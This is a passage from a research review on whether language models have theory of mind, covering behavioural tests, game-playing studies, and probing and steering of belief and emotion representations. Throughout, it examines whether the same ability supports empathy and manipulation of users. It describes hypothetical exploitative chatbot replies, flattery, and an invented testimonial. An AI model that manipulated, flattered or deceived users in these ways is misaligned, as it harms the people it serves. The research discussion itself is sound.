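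The judgement scores call for some caution because "Was that reasonable?" can be read two ways. A model might be judging Mary's purchase by the fact that the chips were mouldy instead of by what she knew. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than models do, so people seem to settle on the intended reading. The behaviour questions are less ambiguous, and GPT-5 still got about a third of them wrong.

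Good advice about a quarrel judges the absent friend by what she knew at the time. A model with GPT-4o's habit of inferring what people know but not using it might recognise that the friend had never heard about a cancelled dinner and still call her thoughtless for not mentioning it. The same habit would make a model a poor liar, since a liar has to predict what the victim will do because of a false belief. If the habit carries over to conversation, it should therefore limit both empathy and manipulation, as the common-basis claim predicts, though Gu and colleagues did not test either.

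Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, looked for progress over time across eleven small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, that Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI released in 2023 and 2024. They gave each model a story and two possible answers, then calculated its score by dividing the probability it assigned to the right answer by the total probability it assigned to both. To check basic reading comprehension, they included some questions only about facts, such as where an object had been at the start.

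Language models improved more at reading than at theory of mind. The clearest evidence comes from comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the reading score of Meta's Llama-3-8B from 0.56 to 0.85, but its score fell from 0.36 to 0.20 on questions about what a person would do next after something was hidden from them. Scores on these questions fell in all five pairs of models compared, and every model averaged below 0.6 on every false-belief test. The pattern across successive versions was less uniform, and the Mistral models improved on both reading and false-belief tests.

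These results don't independently support the *SimpleToM* findings, because Aoshima and Akiyama took their false-belief items from the behaviour questions in that dataset. They also gave the fine-tuned models text without the special formatting such models normally receive. This may have lowered the models' accuracy, although their reading scores rose under the same conditions. Aoshima and Akiyama concluded that they could not attribute to the models the abilities needed for manipulative or strategic reasoning. Their conclusion covers only models with at most about eight billion parameters, the newest from October 2024.

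### Whether the answers come from a single theory

Psychologists speak of a *theory* of mind because people seem to use one set of principles about how beliefs and desires lead to action, both to predict what somebody will do and to explain what somebody has done. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o's answers could come from such a theory, even one unlike ours. They ran the tests in November 2024 on the May 2024 version of the model.

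In a scenario called ContainerWorld, a character named Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what each one holds, which may be wrong. He likes at least one of the two fruits and may dislike the other. The task is to predict which container he will open. He should open the box, because it is closer, unless he believes it holds only a fruit he dislikes. The researchers tested GPT-4o on all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

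Researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with those of several simple rule-based models. One included beliefs, desires and effort, and the others each left out at least one of these. GPT-4o agreed best with the complete model, which is some evidence that it has a human-like theory of mind. However, "box" is the right prediction 85% of the time, so GPT-4o could get most answers right by always choosing it.

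The researchers then translated every combination into a different setting, MovieWorld, where the character is at a foreign film festival with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90. The genres are action, romance or a mixture, and waiting replaces walking. The logic is the same, so a model applying a general theory should give matching answers in both worlds. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at only 0.48 between the two worlds. Its inferences about what a character believed carried over fairly well (0.78), but its inferences about what a character wanted hardly did (0.18).

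A final test checked whether GPT-4o's predictions and explanations agreed with each other within one world. Suppose it predicts a 90% chance that Jason walks to the basket if he dislikes apples and a 10% chance if he likes them. If it then learns that Jason did walk to the basket, and had no prior reason to favour either desire, it should be 90% confident that he dislikes apples. This follows from Bayes' rule, which in the paper's notation is P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) · P(m), where m is the mental state to infer, a is the action and n stands for the other mental states. GPT-4o's answers were far from consistent with this rule. They also fell short on a more lenient test, which required only that the mental state GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the action it was explaining.

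Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is socially proficient without having a theory of mind. The evidence that the model is inconsistent is strong, but the evidence that its answers don't carry over between settings is somewhat weaker, because waiting an hour and a half is a bigger sacrifice than crossing a room, and people might not treat the two settings identically either. The researchers expected other models to fail in the same way but tested only GPT-4o. They also used its probabilities for short answers, so their results don't show what a reasoning model would do with time to check its own consistency.

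### Playing against an opponent

A model reading a story is an onlooker, but in a game it has to act on its view of the other player, who is doing the same. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had 251 people and 2,099 model "agents" play two such games. Each agent is a single run of a model through a game, and all of them come from only four models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek chat model. The researchers ran them between August and October 2025.

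In each round of the inspection game, the participant, as an employee, chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by shirking if the employer doesn't inspect and by working if the employer does. The employer was a computer program that learned from the employee's choices and took into account how its own choices affected the employee. The 67 participants each played 150 rounds and thought they were facing another person.

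On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek earned 0.371 and 0.359. Both shirked in more than 95% of rounds, whatever the employer did. When the researchers asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own, GPT-4.1's average rose to 0.556, about the same as people's, and DeepSeek's rose to 0.502.

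Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices more accurately than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, yet both earned more with the prompt than before. Their higher earnings therefore don't show that the prompt made them think about the employer and predict it better. The employer learned from what the employee did, so any change that made a model less predictable was also likely to raise its earnings.

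### What fitting a model to the choices adds

To tell these apart, Sohail and colleagues wrote several ways of playing as equations and tested which best explained each group's round-by-round choices. They compared three kinds of learning.

A player who uses reinforcement learning ignores the opponent and repeats whatever has paid well. A player who uses what game theorists call fictitious play keeps an estimate p of how likely the employer is not to inspect, and revises it after every round:

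new p = p + η(P − p)

Here P is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 if it did, and η sets how fast the player learns. Suppose the estimate p is 0.5, η is 0.3 and the employer doesn't inspect. The estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, which makes shirking look more attractive. This player has a first-order belief about the opponent.

The third kind of player, who uses influence play, also considers what the employer is learning about the employee. The equation gains a term:

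new p = p + η(P − p) + κ(Q − q)

Q is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if not, q is the player's estimate of how likely the employer thought the employee was to work, and κ is the weight the player gives to this second-order belief. When p is 0.5, the researchers' formula sets q at 0.2. If the employee has just shirked and κ is 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.02, and the estimate rises only to 0.63 because the player expects the employer to notice the shirking and become a little more likely to inspect. When κ is zero, influence play is the same as fictitious play.

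Fitting means finding the values of η, κ and a randomness setting that make the observed choices most probable. A more flexible equation can always be made to fit past choices, so the researchers compared the equations by how well they predicted choices held back from the fitting. They also included a player who works at a fixed rate and learns nothing.

Influence play best described how people and GPT-5 played. When the models had to predict the employer first, it also best described GPT-4.1 and Gemini, while fictitious play best described DeepSeek. Without that prompt, reinforcement learning best described DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, and no learning equation described Gemini better than the fixed rate did. The prediction prompt therefore changed how these three models played, even where their predictions were poor.

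The best-fitting equation can still fit badly, so the researchers simulated new games from each one and compared them with the real games. For people, the simulated earnings and rates of working and switching were all close to the observed values. For DeepSeek without the prompt, the reinforcement learning equation produced a simulated employee who worked 66% of the time, while the model had worked 1.4% of the time. For GPT-5, the influence play equation reproduced the earnings and the amount of work, but the simulated player changed its choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5. GPT-5 played something like influence play, but the equation doesn't explain all of its behaviour.

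### Reasoning one step further than the opponent

The other game was rock-paper-scissors, in which you have to reason exactly one level deeper than your opponent to win. If you have both played mostly rock, a level 0 opponent keeps playing rock, so you win with paper. A level 1 opponent expects rock from you and plays paper, so you win with scissors. A level 2 opponent expects you to answer its rock with paper and plays scissors, so you win with rock. Reasoning too deeply can also make you lose, because scissors loses to a level 0 opponent's rock.

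People played 40 rounds against a program at each of these levels, while each model agent played 40 rounds against a program at only one level. For the models, the letters J, Q and Z replaced the usual names, because models are known to favour some of those names over others. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level. Its score rose by about 0.06 points per round with each increase in the opponent's level, while people's scores fell by about 0.03. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.23 per level, or by 0.12 when it had to predict the opponent's move first.

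Sohail and colleagues then fitted an equation for a player who starts out unsure of the opponent's level and updates that belief as evidence comes in. According to this analysis, GPT-5 settled one level above its opponent, whether the opponent played at level 0, 1 or 2. People did so clearly against level 0, partly against level 1 and not at all against level 2. The analysis had to leave out the 45% of rounds in which no single level stood out. Players who adapted correctly more often also did not score reliably higher.

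GPT-5 did have an advantage over people in this version of the game, but the conditions favoured it. Every prompt included a record of the last ten rounds, and GPT-5 could reason for as long as it needed. People had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. The opponents were programs that followed fixed rules, which a system good at finding patterns in sequences might work out without attributing thoughts to anybody. Hundreds of runs of GPT-5 are also not comparable to hundreds of people. The runs hardly differ from one another, so they give a precise measure of how this one model plays but little evidence about models in general.

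Both games reward outwitting somebody, but neither involves talking to them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses a multi-step persuasion task, which is closer to manipulation.

GPT-5 got about a third of the behaviour questions in *SimpleToM* wrong. A model that can out-think people at rock-paper-scissors ought to be able to work out that a shopper will pay for a can of mouldy chips if she has no reason to suspect the mould. A plausible explanation is that a game makes it obvious that the other player's thinking matters, while the story draws attention to the mould. The effect of reminders on older models fits this explanation, though nobody ran the reminder test on GPT-5.

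### What is settled and what is not

The scores are strong evidence that leading models can usually identify what a character in a short text knows or believes. By 2024, several models did so more than 95% of the time on new stories created by Gu and colleagues. Researchers now debate how the models do it.

Some critics suspect that models pass these tests by remembering them from training data. Keller and Eisenmann consider it likely that GPT-4's training data included tests from earlier studies, and they describe research in which large models passed the original second-order Sally-Anne test but did not always pass reworded versions. IEEE Spectrum reported that Natalie Shapira, who had helped show that models often rely on shortcuts in such tests, raised the same concern about Strachan's study. Gu and colleagues found that several models judged behaviour better in stories about misleading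 containers than in most other stories, possibly because the models were familiar with a well-known children's test that these stories resemble.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because new stories have no stored answers, and the right move in a game depends on what the opponent has just done. Shortcuts are harder to rule out, because a rule such as "people don't know what is inside closed containers" works for new stories too. Such rules are also part of what people know about minds, and there is no agreement on how many of them make up a theory.

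Kosinski argues that if models pass the tests psychologists use on children, either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman rejects this dilemma because we judge whether somebody understands us partly by what is producing the behaviour. For example, nobody feels greeted by a recorded message that says "have a nice day". He thinks a test can be valid for children, who have seen far less text than a language model, and still prove little about the model. He also warns that any published test questions may end up in the training data of later models.

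This is a good reason for caution, but it also means that no score could decisively refute the sceptical position. Strachan's team says only that the models' behaviour on the tests is indistinguishable from that of people, and Strachan told IEEE Spectrum that there is currently no method for testing whether theory of mind itself exists. Fitting equations to players' choices narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle the question. In rock-paper-scissors, the equation that best described people has the player weigh evidence about the opponent's level by Bayes' rule, while the one that best described GPT-5 uses a rule of thumb instead. Even that difference is uncertain, because the two equations fitted GPT-5's choices equally well until the researchers penalised the more complicated one.

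The common-basis claim requires a model to use a single ability for both empathy and manipulation. That ability doesn't have to work as it does in people, since a model could comfort or deceive someone with an accurate picture of their beliefs however it formed that picture. Muchovej and colleagues' results therefore challenge the claim more than the dispute over human likeness does. If a model has one set of heuristics for fruit in boxes and another for film festivals, it may also have one for consoling people and another for misleading them. Test scores can't show whether the same process produced two good answers, but recordings of a model's activations might.

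## How beliefs and feelings are represented inside the models

Open language models carry information about what the characters in a story believe and how a user feels, and researchers can read some of it from the models' activations. Finding out whether a model uses that information is harder, and researchers have tested this more thoroughly for beliefs than for feelings.

### Training a probe

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on stories from a published collection called BigToM. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers paired each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and gave each pair two labels, one for whether the main character thinks the statement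 is true and one for whether it is true. If Noor saw the swap, both labels are "false". If she missed it, the label for her belief is "true" and the other is still "false".

They then ran each story and statement through Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, and recorded activations at the last token. They took these from the model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For every head and each of the two labels, they trained a separate probe:

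p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the head's activation vector, and the formula turns the probe's weighted sum, w·x + b, into p, the probability that the label is "true". If w·x + b is 2, p is 0.88. The penalty for each example is −log of the probability given to the correct label, which is 0.13 if the label is "true" and 2.13 if it is "false". Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average penalty. The researchers then measured the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training.

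Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes for what the character believed did no better than chance on most heads, but reached over 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. These heads must encode something besides what was true. A probe that detected only what was really in the pitcher would predict Noor's belief correctly when she saw the swap and incorrectly when she didn't, so it would score 50% if the two versions were equally common. On some heads, a single probe could distinguish all four combinations of truth and belief.

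Larger models seem to represent beliefs more clearly. Nguyen reports that Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that probes were more accurate on larger and fine-tuned models, although even Pythia-70m, with only 70 million parameters, accurately represented what was true in the story.

### Why a good probe is not enough

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral directly what characters with false beliefs thought, it chose the right one of two answers only 33% of the time, although a probe could read the right answer from its activations more often than that.

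To test whether the information affects the answers, they steered the model. They picked the heads with the most accurate probes and chose a direction v for each, usually the probe's own weights. As the model produced each token, they added α·s·v to the head's output, where s is how much the activations normally vary along that direction and α is the strength of the push. They also tried random directions, because any disturbance might change a model's answers. These are the percentages of correct answers from Mistral:

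| Direction of steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "the character believes this and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Probes could read the character's belief well, but steering towards that belief changed the answers no more than random steering did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the true state outweighed the signal about the belief. It's also possible that later layers respond to a different direction from the one that works best for reading a belief.

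The combined direction had a large effect, possibly because it pushed the model to answer that the character is mistaken, whatever the story. Scores rose for characters who missed the change and fell for those who saw it, as expected from such a push. But the two versions of a story need opposite answers, so a constant push can increase the number of stories with both versions right only if the model was already more inclined to give that answer in one version than in the other. Mistral's rise from 31% to 58% therefore suggests that its activations already differed depending on whether the character saw the change, and that the push helped this difference affect the answer.

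The same kind of steering helped DeepSeek-7B, a model of similar size, less. Its score rose from 47% to 74% for mistaken characters but fell from 73% to 63% for informed characters, and the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering changed which mistakes DeepSeek made but did not make it much better at telling the versions apart.

These directions also help somewhat with other kinds of question, as they should if they represent belief in general. Zhu and colleagues applied the combined directions they had found with belief questions while Mistral predicted what characters would do, and its score for mistaken characters rose from 30% to 40%. When Mistral had to infer a belief from an action, its score for mistaken characters rose from 22% to 38%, but its score for informed characters fell from 91% to 73%.

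### Following one belief through a model

Steering can show that a representation affects the model's answer without showing how the model arrives at it. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger open model from 2024 with 80 layers. They ran the model on two related stories, copied activations at a chosen token and layer from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as their hypothesis predicted.

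In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The answer emerges roughly as follows:

1. The activations at the names and containers come to hold tags for order of appearance. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second container. The tags are in place at these words in layers 20 to 34.
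2. Copies of both tags reach the word "coffee", where they sit beside another tag that marks coffee as the second drink. "Beer" gets the corresponding tags for Bob, the bottle and the first drink. This is visible in layers 33 to 38.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their tags also travel to the last token of the prompt, where the answer will appear.
4. At the last token, the model looks back for a drink whose tags match. It finds "coffee" and retrieves the tag "second drink", which stays at the last token from layer 34 to layer 52.
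5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model looks back again, this time for whatever carries the tag "second drink", and retrieves the word "coffee".

The model matches tags using attention. It multiplies the activation at the last token by one learned matrix to get a query q, and the activation at each earlier token by another to get a key k. Each earlier token gets a weight proportional to e^(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector. Matching tags make q·k large. If q·k/√d were 4 for "coffee" and 1 for "beer", and there were no other tokens, "coffee" would get 95% of the weight. The attention head would then bring mostly information from "coffee" to the last token.

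The best evidence for the tags is an answer that is wrong for both stories. In the second story, Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from this run into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, because the activation already contained the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", the first drink in the original story. This is the expected result if the copied activation means "first drink".

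A belief can also depend on what somebody has seen. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown" unless the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model gives the added sentence its own tag, which it uses for a further look-back between layers 24 and 31. In these layers, the researchers copied in activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla. This changed the answer only when they replaced the activations at both the added sentence and the question, because replacing only one left tags that no longer matched. The researchers could not establish exactly what this look-back retrieves, but their results are consistent with it retrieving Carla's tag.

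These stories are easier than everyday conversation. The prompt included the rule that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, and an instruction to answer "unknown" otherwise. Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no belief about it, so nobody is mistaken. But Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM stories like Noor's. They also found it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Many smaller models could not do the task reliably. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly 35% of the time when the story did not mention who could see whom, and 9% when it did.

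Looking back isn't specific to reasoning about minds. A model could use the same steps to work out which of two tenants owes which sum, and Prakash and colleagues think the mechanism is important for reasoning about information in a prompt generally. A model that comforts one user and deceives another may look back in both conversations, but it may also do so when it summarises a lease. Showing that empathy and manipulation have a common basis in theory of mind would therefore require a more specific overlap.

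### Damaging a few parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers fixed by training, unlike its activations, which change with every prompt. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that false-belief performance depends on. They estimated each parameter's importance as the average of g² over a set of belief stories, where g is how steeply the model's error on a story changes with that parameter. They selected the most important parameters, excluded those that also mattered most for ordinary text, and replaced each remaining one with the average of the other values in its matrix.

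Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with eight billion, was enough to impair performance. Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of true- and false-belief stories fell from 62% to 49%. Its score fell from 66% to 32% on the false-belief stories about misleading containers, and from 48% to 20% on those about moved objects. Random changes had no such effect.

The same changes also made most of the models worse at repeating a passage from the prompt and at general exam questions, so these parameters may not be specific to theory of mind. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these models encode the position of each token. A model that loses track of word order would probably do badly on a story about who put what in which box, whether or not the question is about beliefs.

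The results were also uneven. On false-belief stories about containers, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 88% to 96%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 19% to 55%. Both models' scores fell sharply on some of the matching true-belief stories, so the damage may have made them more likely to attribute false beliefs to everyone. Jamba-1.5-Mini, which encodes position differently, did slightly better overall after the change. The results reported for each model come from whichever version of the change did the most harm, so the average effect of such changes is probably smaller than reported.

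Damaging these parameters is therefore not selective enough to test whether empathy and manipulation both depend on theory of mind, since a model that understands text poorly would probably get worse at both comforting and deceiving people.

### Reading a user's feelings

Probes for emotion are hard to interpret because users who are upset usually say so. A probe that seems to detect an understanding of grief may only be detecting the word "funeral". Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, addressed this by comparing their probes with a classifier that used only weighted word counts. They took 400 short descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions, including lonely, terrified, furious and grateful, and ran them through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They averaged the activations over each description's tokens and trained a probe at every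 layer.

The best probe, at layer 11 of 28, identified the right emotion for 63.6% of the descriptions held back for testing, compared with 10% for guessing. Word counts alone gave 54.6%, and a probe on the model's input, before any layer had processed it, gave 54.5%. The first eleven layers therefore added about nine percentage points to the accuracy possible from the words alone.

Little of that nine-point difference comes from telling similar feelings apart. When a probe had to choose only between afraid and terrified, it was right 60.3% of the time, slightly less often than word counts. It did much better with devastated and sad (75.5%, against 66.7% for word counts) and with furious and grateful (98.0% against 87.5%). Some of the confusion between afraid and terrified is understandable, since people describing their fears may not choose carefully between the two words.

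Bollepally and colleagues then had the model reply to 200 opening messages, 20 for each emotion, and asked whether the user's emotion was still present in the reply. They defined a direction for each emotion as the average activation for that emotion minus the average for all ten. They measured how closely a text's activations lined up with that direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average alignment with the user's emotion was 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies. In 77% of the pairs, the reply was less aligned with that emotion than the message was. Alignment fell most for furious and angry users and rose for grateful users.

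The researchers use "cognitive empathy" for representing a user's emotion and "affective empathy" for responding to it appropriately, although affective empathy usually means sharing the other person's feeling. The alignment score doesn't measure whether a reply is appropriate, since a calm answer to a furious message should lower it. Bollepally and colleagues say the fall may reflect a supportive reply or a general preference for positive language that the model acquired in fine-tuning.

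In the quarrel with Ruth, the exploitative reply might well score higher than the caring one, because it gives the user more to fear and so could stay closer to the direction for "afraid". A reply's alignment score therefore doesn't show whether it is kind or cold.

Bollepally and colleagues' study also has simpler problems. Its prompt cast the model as a medical assistant and asked for only one or two sentences. The emotion labels describe a whole situation, which the opening message may not reveal. In one message labelled "furious", the user says only that they spent five hours baking a cake. While replying, the model gave 1.89 times as much attention to tokens in the user's message that lined up with the emotion as to the message's other tokens, but this doesn't show that those tokens shaped the replies. The researchers did not steer the model, and they say the way to find out whether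 the replies depend on these representations would be to steer or remove them.

### Whether beliefs and feelings go together

If changing how a model handles beliefs also changes how it handles feelings, that is some evidence that the two share a basis. Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, claim to have found such an effect in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model from 2025. They built a steering direction from the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers about characters' beliefs. Steering raised accuracy on 1,000 false-belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%.

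While steering Gemma, Chulo and Joshi monitored its activations with 45 probes for what they call cognitive actions, such as questioning an assumption or identifying an emotion. They trained the probes on short first-person narratives written by Gemma itself. They measured each action by counting the layers between 10 and 20 in which its probe detected it. With steering, the count for perceiving emotion rose by 1.73 layers according to the paper's results, or 2.23 according to its abstract. The counts for questioning and for looking for a single best answer fell. Chulo and Joshi conclude that successful theory of mind in language models comes from emotional understanding rather than analytical reasoning.

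The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Each question had two answers, and even the steered model did worse than it would have by guessing. All the questions were about false beliefs, so steering the model towards saying that characters are mistaken would have raised its score without improving its understanding. Steering corrected 217 answers but made about 75 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 142. Chulo and Joshi report no comparison with steering in a random direction.

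The link with emotion is weaker still. Chulo and Joshi did not test the model on recognising feelings, so the only improvement related to emotion was in the probe readings. Those probes may respond to any text about a person's inner life, and a sentence about what Noor believes is closer to that than a sentence about milk. To show that emotional processing improves answers about beliefs, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the improvement disappeared.

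### Reading and changing the user model

Characters in stories and users who describe a bad day both appear in the text, but a chatbot can also infer facts about a user that the user never mentions. Nguyen reports that Staab and colleagues (2024) found that language models can infer an author's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from their writing, even after it has been anonymised.

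In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a chatbot's activations to detect what it had inferred about the user's characteristics. They also built a display that let people see and change these inferences. Nguyen reports that the probes were almost perfectly accurate at first and about 80% accurate on average in conversations with real people. The probes became more accurate as a conversation went on.

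To test whether empathy and manipulation have a common basis in theory of mind, it is more informative to change the model's representation of the user than its inferences about a character in a story, because users are the people a chatbot comforts or exploits. But these probes detect lasting traits, and probes for what the user currently believes and fears would be closer to theory of mind.

### The missing experiment

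The method in *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) comes closest to testing both uses of theory of mind, empathy and manipulation. Li, Shi and Deng applied it to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models from 2024. They started from a failure that resembles the gap between knowing what people believe and using that knowledge. In a negotiation over camping supplies, a model can correctly say that the other side wants firewood and then offer water.

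Their method uses two copies of a model. The first copy processes the conversation, and the researchers insert its activations into the second copy, which has to answer questions such as how much each side wants food, water and firewood. When it answers wrongly, training adjusts a small set of added parameters in the early layers of the first copy, so that its activations become a better source of answers. The second copy stays fixed. Later it gets the improved activations along with an instruction to write the next line of the negotiation. (Li and colleagues call this steering, but it involves training, whereas Zhu's team added a direction to an otherwise unchanged model.)

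Human judges scored the lines from 0 to 1. For Llama-3-8B, the average score for understanding the other side rose from 0.165 to 0.485, and the score for negotiation strategy rose from 0.460 to 0.595. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.310 and 0.560, so the advantage in strategy was small. For Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage in strategy was larger, with a score of 0.680 against 0.515 for ordinary fine-tuning. These results suggest that better information about what someone wants can make a model better at bargaining with them.

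Li and colleagues also conclude that models represent mental states mostly in their early layers, whereas Zhu's and Bollepally's teams got their best results from the middle layers. The difference may come from the method. Activations from the first few layers are still close to the original words, and the second copy can do its own reasoning with them. Consistent with this, activations from layer 0 were nearly as useful for inferring desires as those from the best layer.

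Li and colleagues' scores for understanding and strategy don't separate empathy from manipulation. In one persuasion example, the altered Qwen model speaks as Bob, who wants Alice to buy an electric violin. It says it completely understands, acknowledges how attached players are to their wooden violins, and mentions a friend who is a classical violinist. Li and colleagues label this reply as accurate theory of mind and empathy. The friend does no harm in a role-play, but a shop's chatbot that said the same thing to a customer would be inventing a testimonial.

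None of these studies altered a model's representation of somebody's beliefs or feelings and then measured both empathic and manipulative behaviour. That experiment would be the most direct test of whether empathy and manipulation share a common basis. Experiments that steer a model towards antisocial traits can't replace it, because they change how the model tends to act rather than what it has inferred about the user.

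In the quarrel with Ruth, for example, researchers could run a model on two versions of the user's message, one in which she thinks the silence means the friendship is over and one in which she thinks Ruth is just busy. They would find the activations that represent this difference and copy them from one run into the other, once with the model instructed to support the user and once with it instructed to keep her on the app. Independent judges would rate how supportive and how manipulative the replies are, without knowing which came from altered runs.

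If one representation serves both uses, altering it so that the user no longer seems to fear a loss should stop the supportive reply from reassuring her about it and the exploitative reply from playing on it. If only one reply changes, the two uses depend on at least partly different information. If neither changes, the replies may come from a learned style, or the researchers may have altered the wrong thing. To distinguish these explanations, they would also have to ask the altered model what the user believes. They could check whether the intervention had simply damaged the model by making random changes of the same size and by testing the model on a few unrelated tasks.

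The work on look-backs suggests that this will be harder than it sounds. Llama-3-70B-Instruct seems to store the pieces of Bob's belief and combine them when a question requires it, rather than storing the finished belief in one place. A model might combine the pieces again at several points in a long reply, and researchers would have to intervene at each one. They also need full access to the model's activations, which outside researchers have only for open models. For closed models such as GPT-5, the developers would have to run the experiment themselves or give others access.

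## How perspective-taking enters moral advice and emotional support

People who give advice about a relationship usually try to imagine how it looks to the people in it. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues, 2024), 360 people wrote advice for a friend whose relationship was in trouble and then described how they had approached the task. About 60% described some form of perspective-taking. Language models now write advice that readers often rate above advice from people, but these ratings don't show that the models arrive at their advice the way people do.

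### One dilemma in four steps

A man writes to a chatbot about his sister Helen. He lost his job in March and told only her. At lunch on Sunday, she asked him in front of their parents how the job search was going. Their father, who had just lent him money for a flat, left the table and hasn't spoken to him since. Helen says she thought their parents already knew. The man thinks she did it because she resents the loan, and he asks whether it would be wrong not to invite her to his wedding.

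Good advice on this message takes roughly four steps:

1. Work out what the user believes and feels. He believes that Helen exposed him on purpose. He is angry and humiliated, and probably also ashamed of having hidden the news from someone who was lending him money.
2. Work out how Helen sees it. If he never told her it was a secret, she may think he is punishing her for an innocent question.
3. Judge what Helen meant separately from what happened. Their father would have walked out whether she had planned it or had simply assumed that everybody knew.
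4. Choose what to say. A useful reply might ask whether he had told Helen to keep the news to herself, and suggest that he talk to her before deciding about the wedding. It might also mention that leaving her out won't repair things with his father.

A model can go wrong at any of these points. It might misread the user, as in Street's example of a model that takes frustration with a boss as a wish to resign. It might accept his theory about Helen as fact, or judge her intentions by their father's reaction. It might also get all of this right and then ignore it in its reply, as GPT-4o often did when judging characters in *SimpleToM*, or use it to tell him what he wants to hear.

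A reply can sound like the product of perspective-taking when none took place. For example, "That must have been humiliating" suits almost any message about a relative who said the wrong thing at lunch, so replies alone are weak evidence of how a model produced them.

### Judging someone who isn't there

When a man asks a chatbot about a conflict with his sister, the chatbot has to judge her from his account because she can't give her side. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models who was to blame in conflicts narrated by one of the people involved, then altered the text and checked whether the verdict changed.

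Verdicts that blamed the other person changed in 8.9% of cases, while verdicts that blamed the narrator changed in 29.8%. The least stable verdicts were that everyone was at fault (50.6%) and that nobody was (54.0%). If Helen's question was innocent, the right verdict may well be one of these two. Some of the difference in stability may be justified, since narrators choose what to include, and a story that makes the other person look bad will often still do so after a few edits.

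The researchers also added remarks intended to sway the models, which changed between 10.0% and 12.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. Models tended to put more blame on narrators who criticised themselves, and narrators' attempts to justify themselves tended to backfire. Such remarks can be relevant, because a man who admits that he often hides things from his family has given a reason to blame him for Sunday. But they are not evidence of what Helen knew, so they shouldn't change a model's view of her intentions.

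Models may also be too charitable about people's motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) describes a probe for motive, trained on accounts that keep the event and background the same but vary the motive among four options. The models represented malice too weakly and reported good motives too often. Aggressive children and people with paranoia tend to make the opposite mistake and see an intent to harm where there is none.

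This bias would help Helen if her question was innocent. It would hurt a user whose partner humiliates her on purpose and explains it away each time. The probe can detect only information that lies along one direction in the activations, so a weak reading doesn't prove that a model has no information about malice. The researchers saw the same behaviour in four leading models from another family, but they couldn't check whether it had the same cause without access to those models' weights.

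A model could have both tendencies, since it is possible to blame Helen firmly for carelessness without suspecting her of malice.

### Intention and outcome

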